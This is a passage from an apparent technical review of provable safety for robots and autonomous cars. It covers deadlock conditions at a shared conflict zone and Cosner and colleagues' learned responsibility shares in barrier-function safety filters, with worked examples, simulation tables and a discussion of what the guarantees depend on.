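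Rostomyan and colleagues study robots on straight corridors that meet in one conflict zone. A central controller chooses every robot's acceleration, balancing the robots' desired speeds against a *yielding matrix* that specifies how strongly each robot should give way to each of the others. They define a deadlock as a state in which all robots are stationary with zero acceleration and none has cleared the zone. They prove that this cannot happen if every robot's own controller would accelerate from rest and there is one robot to which all the others yield. At a standstill, the safety constraint does not depend on acceleration, so the central controller accelerates that robot.

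The definition no longer applies once one robot has cleared the zone, so the result does not guarantee that the others get through. The simulations involved only two robots. When the robot with priority broke down 10 metres from the centre, the other went first. When the robot with priority broke down inside the zone, the other stopped safely at the edge but made no further progress.

| Method | What the proof establishes | Main conditions | Simulated tests |
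|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | No collisions, and every car eventually arrives | Few cars, traffic lights, perfect communication | 300 runs without a collision or deadlock |
| Eder and colleagues | No collisions, and every goal left in place is completed | A spare parking position, and movements that always finish | 59% more orders than a tuned commercial planner |
| Rostomyan and colleagues | No collisions, and no standstill of all robots before the first clears the zone | Identical robots, central control, one robot with priority over all others | Two robots, with and without a breakdown |

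### Drivers who have agreed to nothing

Human drivers follow habits about who gives way, even though they don't count tokens or obey a central controller. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cosner, Chen and colleagues tried to learn these habits from recorded traffic and build them into a safety filter.

In the earlier example of two filtered cars, each filter was responsible for half of the limit on how fast the barrier function h could fall. Both cars stopped short of the crossing point. Cosner and colleagues let the shares differ. If the cars are s_A and s_B metres from the crossing point and travel at speeds v_A and v_B, their constraints are

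−2·s_A·v_A + h/2 ≥ r_A and −2·s_B·v_B + h/2 ≥ r_B,

with r_A + r_B ≥ 0. A positive r means that a car must do more than its half. Adding the two inequalities gives dh/dt + h ≥ 0, which is the barrier inequality, so the cars are safe if both keep their shares.

Suppose both cars are 5 metres away at 1 m/s and must stay 4 metres apart. If car B takes all the responsibility (r_B = h/2 and r_A = −h/2), it has to stop at once, and car A can cross without slowing down. If they shared it equally at the same distances, neither would get through.

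Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network on human driving in Boston's Seaport district to predict each car's share of responsibility from a map image and the cars' positions and speeds. A recording cannot show whether a driver slowed down because they had to or because they wanted to, so the method chooses the largest shares that the recorded behaviour allows. The trained network assigns more responsibility to a car behind than to the car in front, and more to a car stopped at an intersection than to one already crossing.

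They then ran 120 simulated ten-second scenarios. The ego vehicle's controller deliberately accelerated too much, and the filter had to correct it.

| | Worst-case assumptions | Equal shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the constraint | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Safety violations | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |

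The learned shares let the car travel about 6% further than the worst-case filter, with the same rate of safety violations. But if the violation rates count scenarios, they represent one, three and one out of 120, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The worst-case filter also had violations, partly because all three filters could relax their constraints when no action satisfied them.

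### When a driver does not keep to the learned share

The safety theorem requires every car to keep its share in every state. If car B in the example ignores its share and drives on at 1 m/s, car A begins to slow only 3.4 metres from the crossing point. Less than a second later, the cars are closer than the 4 metres the rule requires. Car A is then 3.0 metres from the crossing point, and if it stops there, B passes 3.0 metres in front of it. With equal shares, A would have started to slow at 4 metres and B would have passed 3.3 metres in front, which is still too close. Safety with equal shares therefore also depends on the other driver, though a little less.

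Cosner and colleagues defend such assumptions on the ground that drivers already expect reasonable care from one another, and so can stay safe without explicit coordination. The 44% figure supports this view, because a car will not fit into traffic if its filter rules out nearly half of what human drivers do. The car with an 80-metre view that prepares for every possible acceleration never crosses.

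The opposing view is that the proof now depends on a prediction about how other road users will behave. Recorded drivers broke the learned constraint in almost a tenth of the validation data. The theorem remains true, but it guarantees nothing once the prediction fails. Suppose one driver in 10,000 fails to give way as predicted, and a car relies on such a prediction 50 times a day. The prediction will then fail about once every 200 days for each car, and five times a day across a fleet of 1,000. Most of these failures need not end in a crash, but we can't tell from the proof how many do.

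The prediction may also become less accurate once automated cars are common, because the shares come from people driving among other people. Drivers who notice that a robotaxi always brakes for them may stop giving way to it.

Even after a crash, it can be hard to decide who departed from their share. Cosner and colleagues analysed a crash in which one car turned onto a road in front of another. The turning car had the larger share at first, but the shares then became similar, and the other driver kept accelerating. They concluded that this other driver was ultimately to blame, but acknowledged that the analysis is subjective. Another investigator could reasonably blame the driver who turned.

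Letting a car pull out in front of other road users always requires some assumption that they will let it through, so what matters in practice is how long the car depends on that assumption. In the example, A can check B's speed from the start. If B has not begun to stop when both are 5 metres away, A still has a metre, or one second at its speed, to stop outside the 4-metre zone. Once A has stopped there, the rule holds whatever B does. The remaining risk is that B stops as expected and then sets off again after A has entered the zone.
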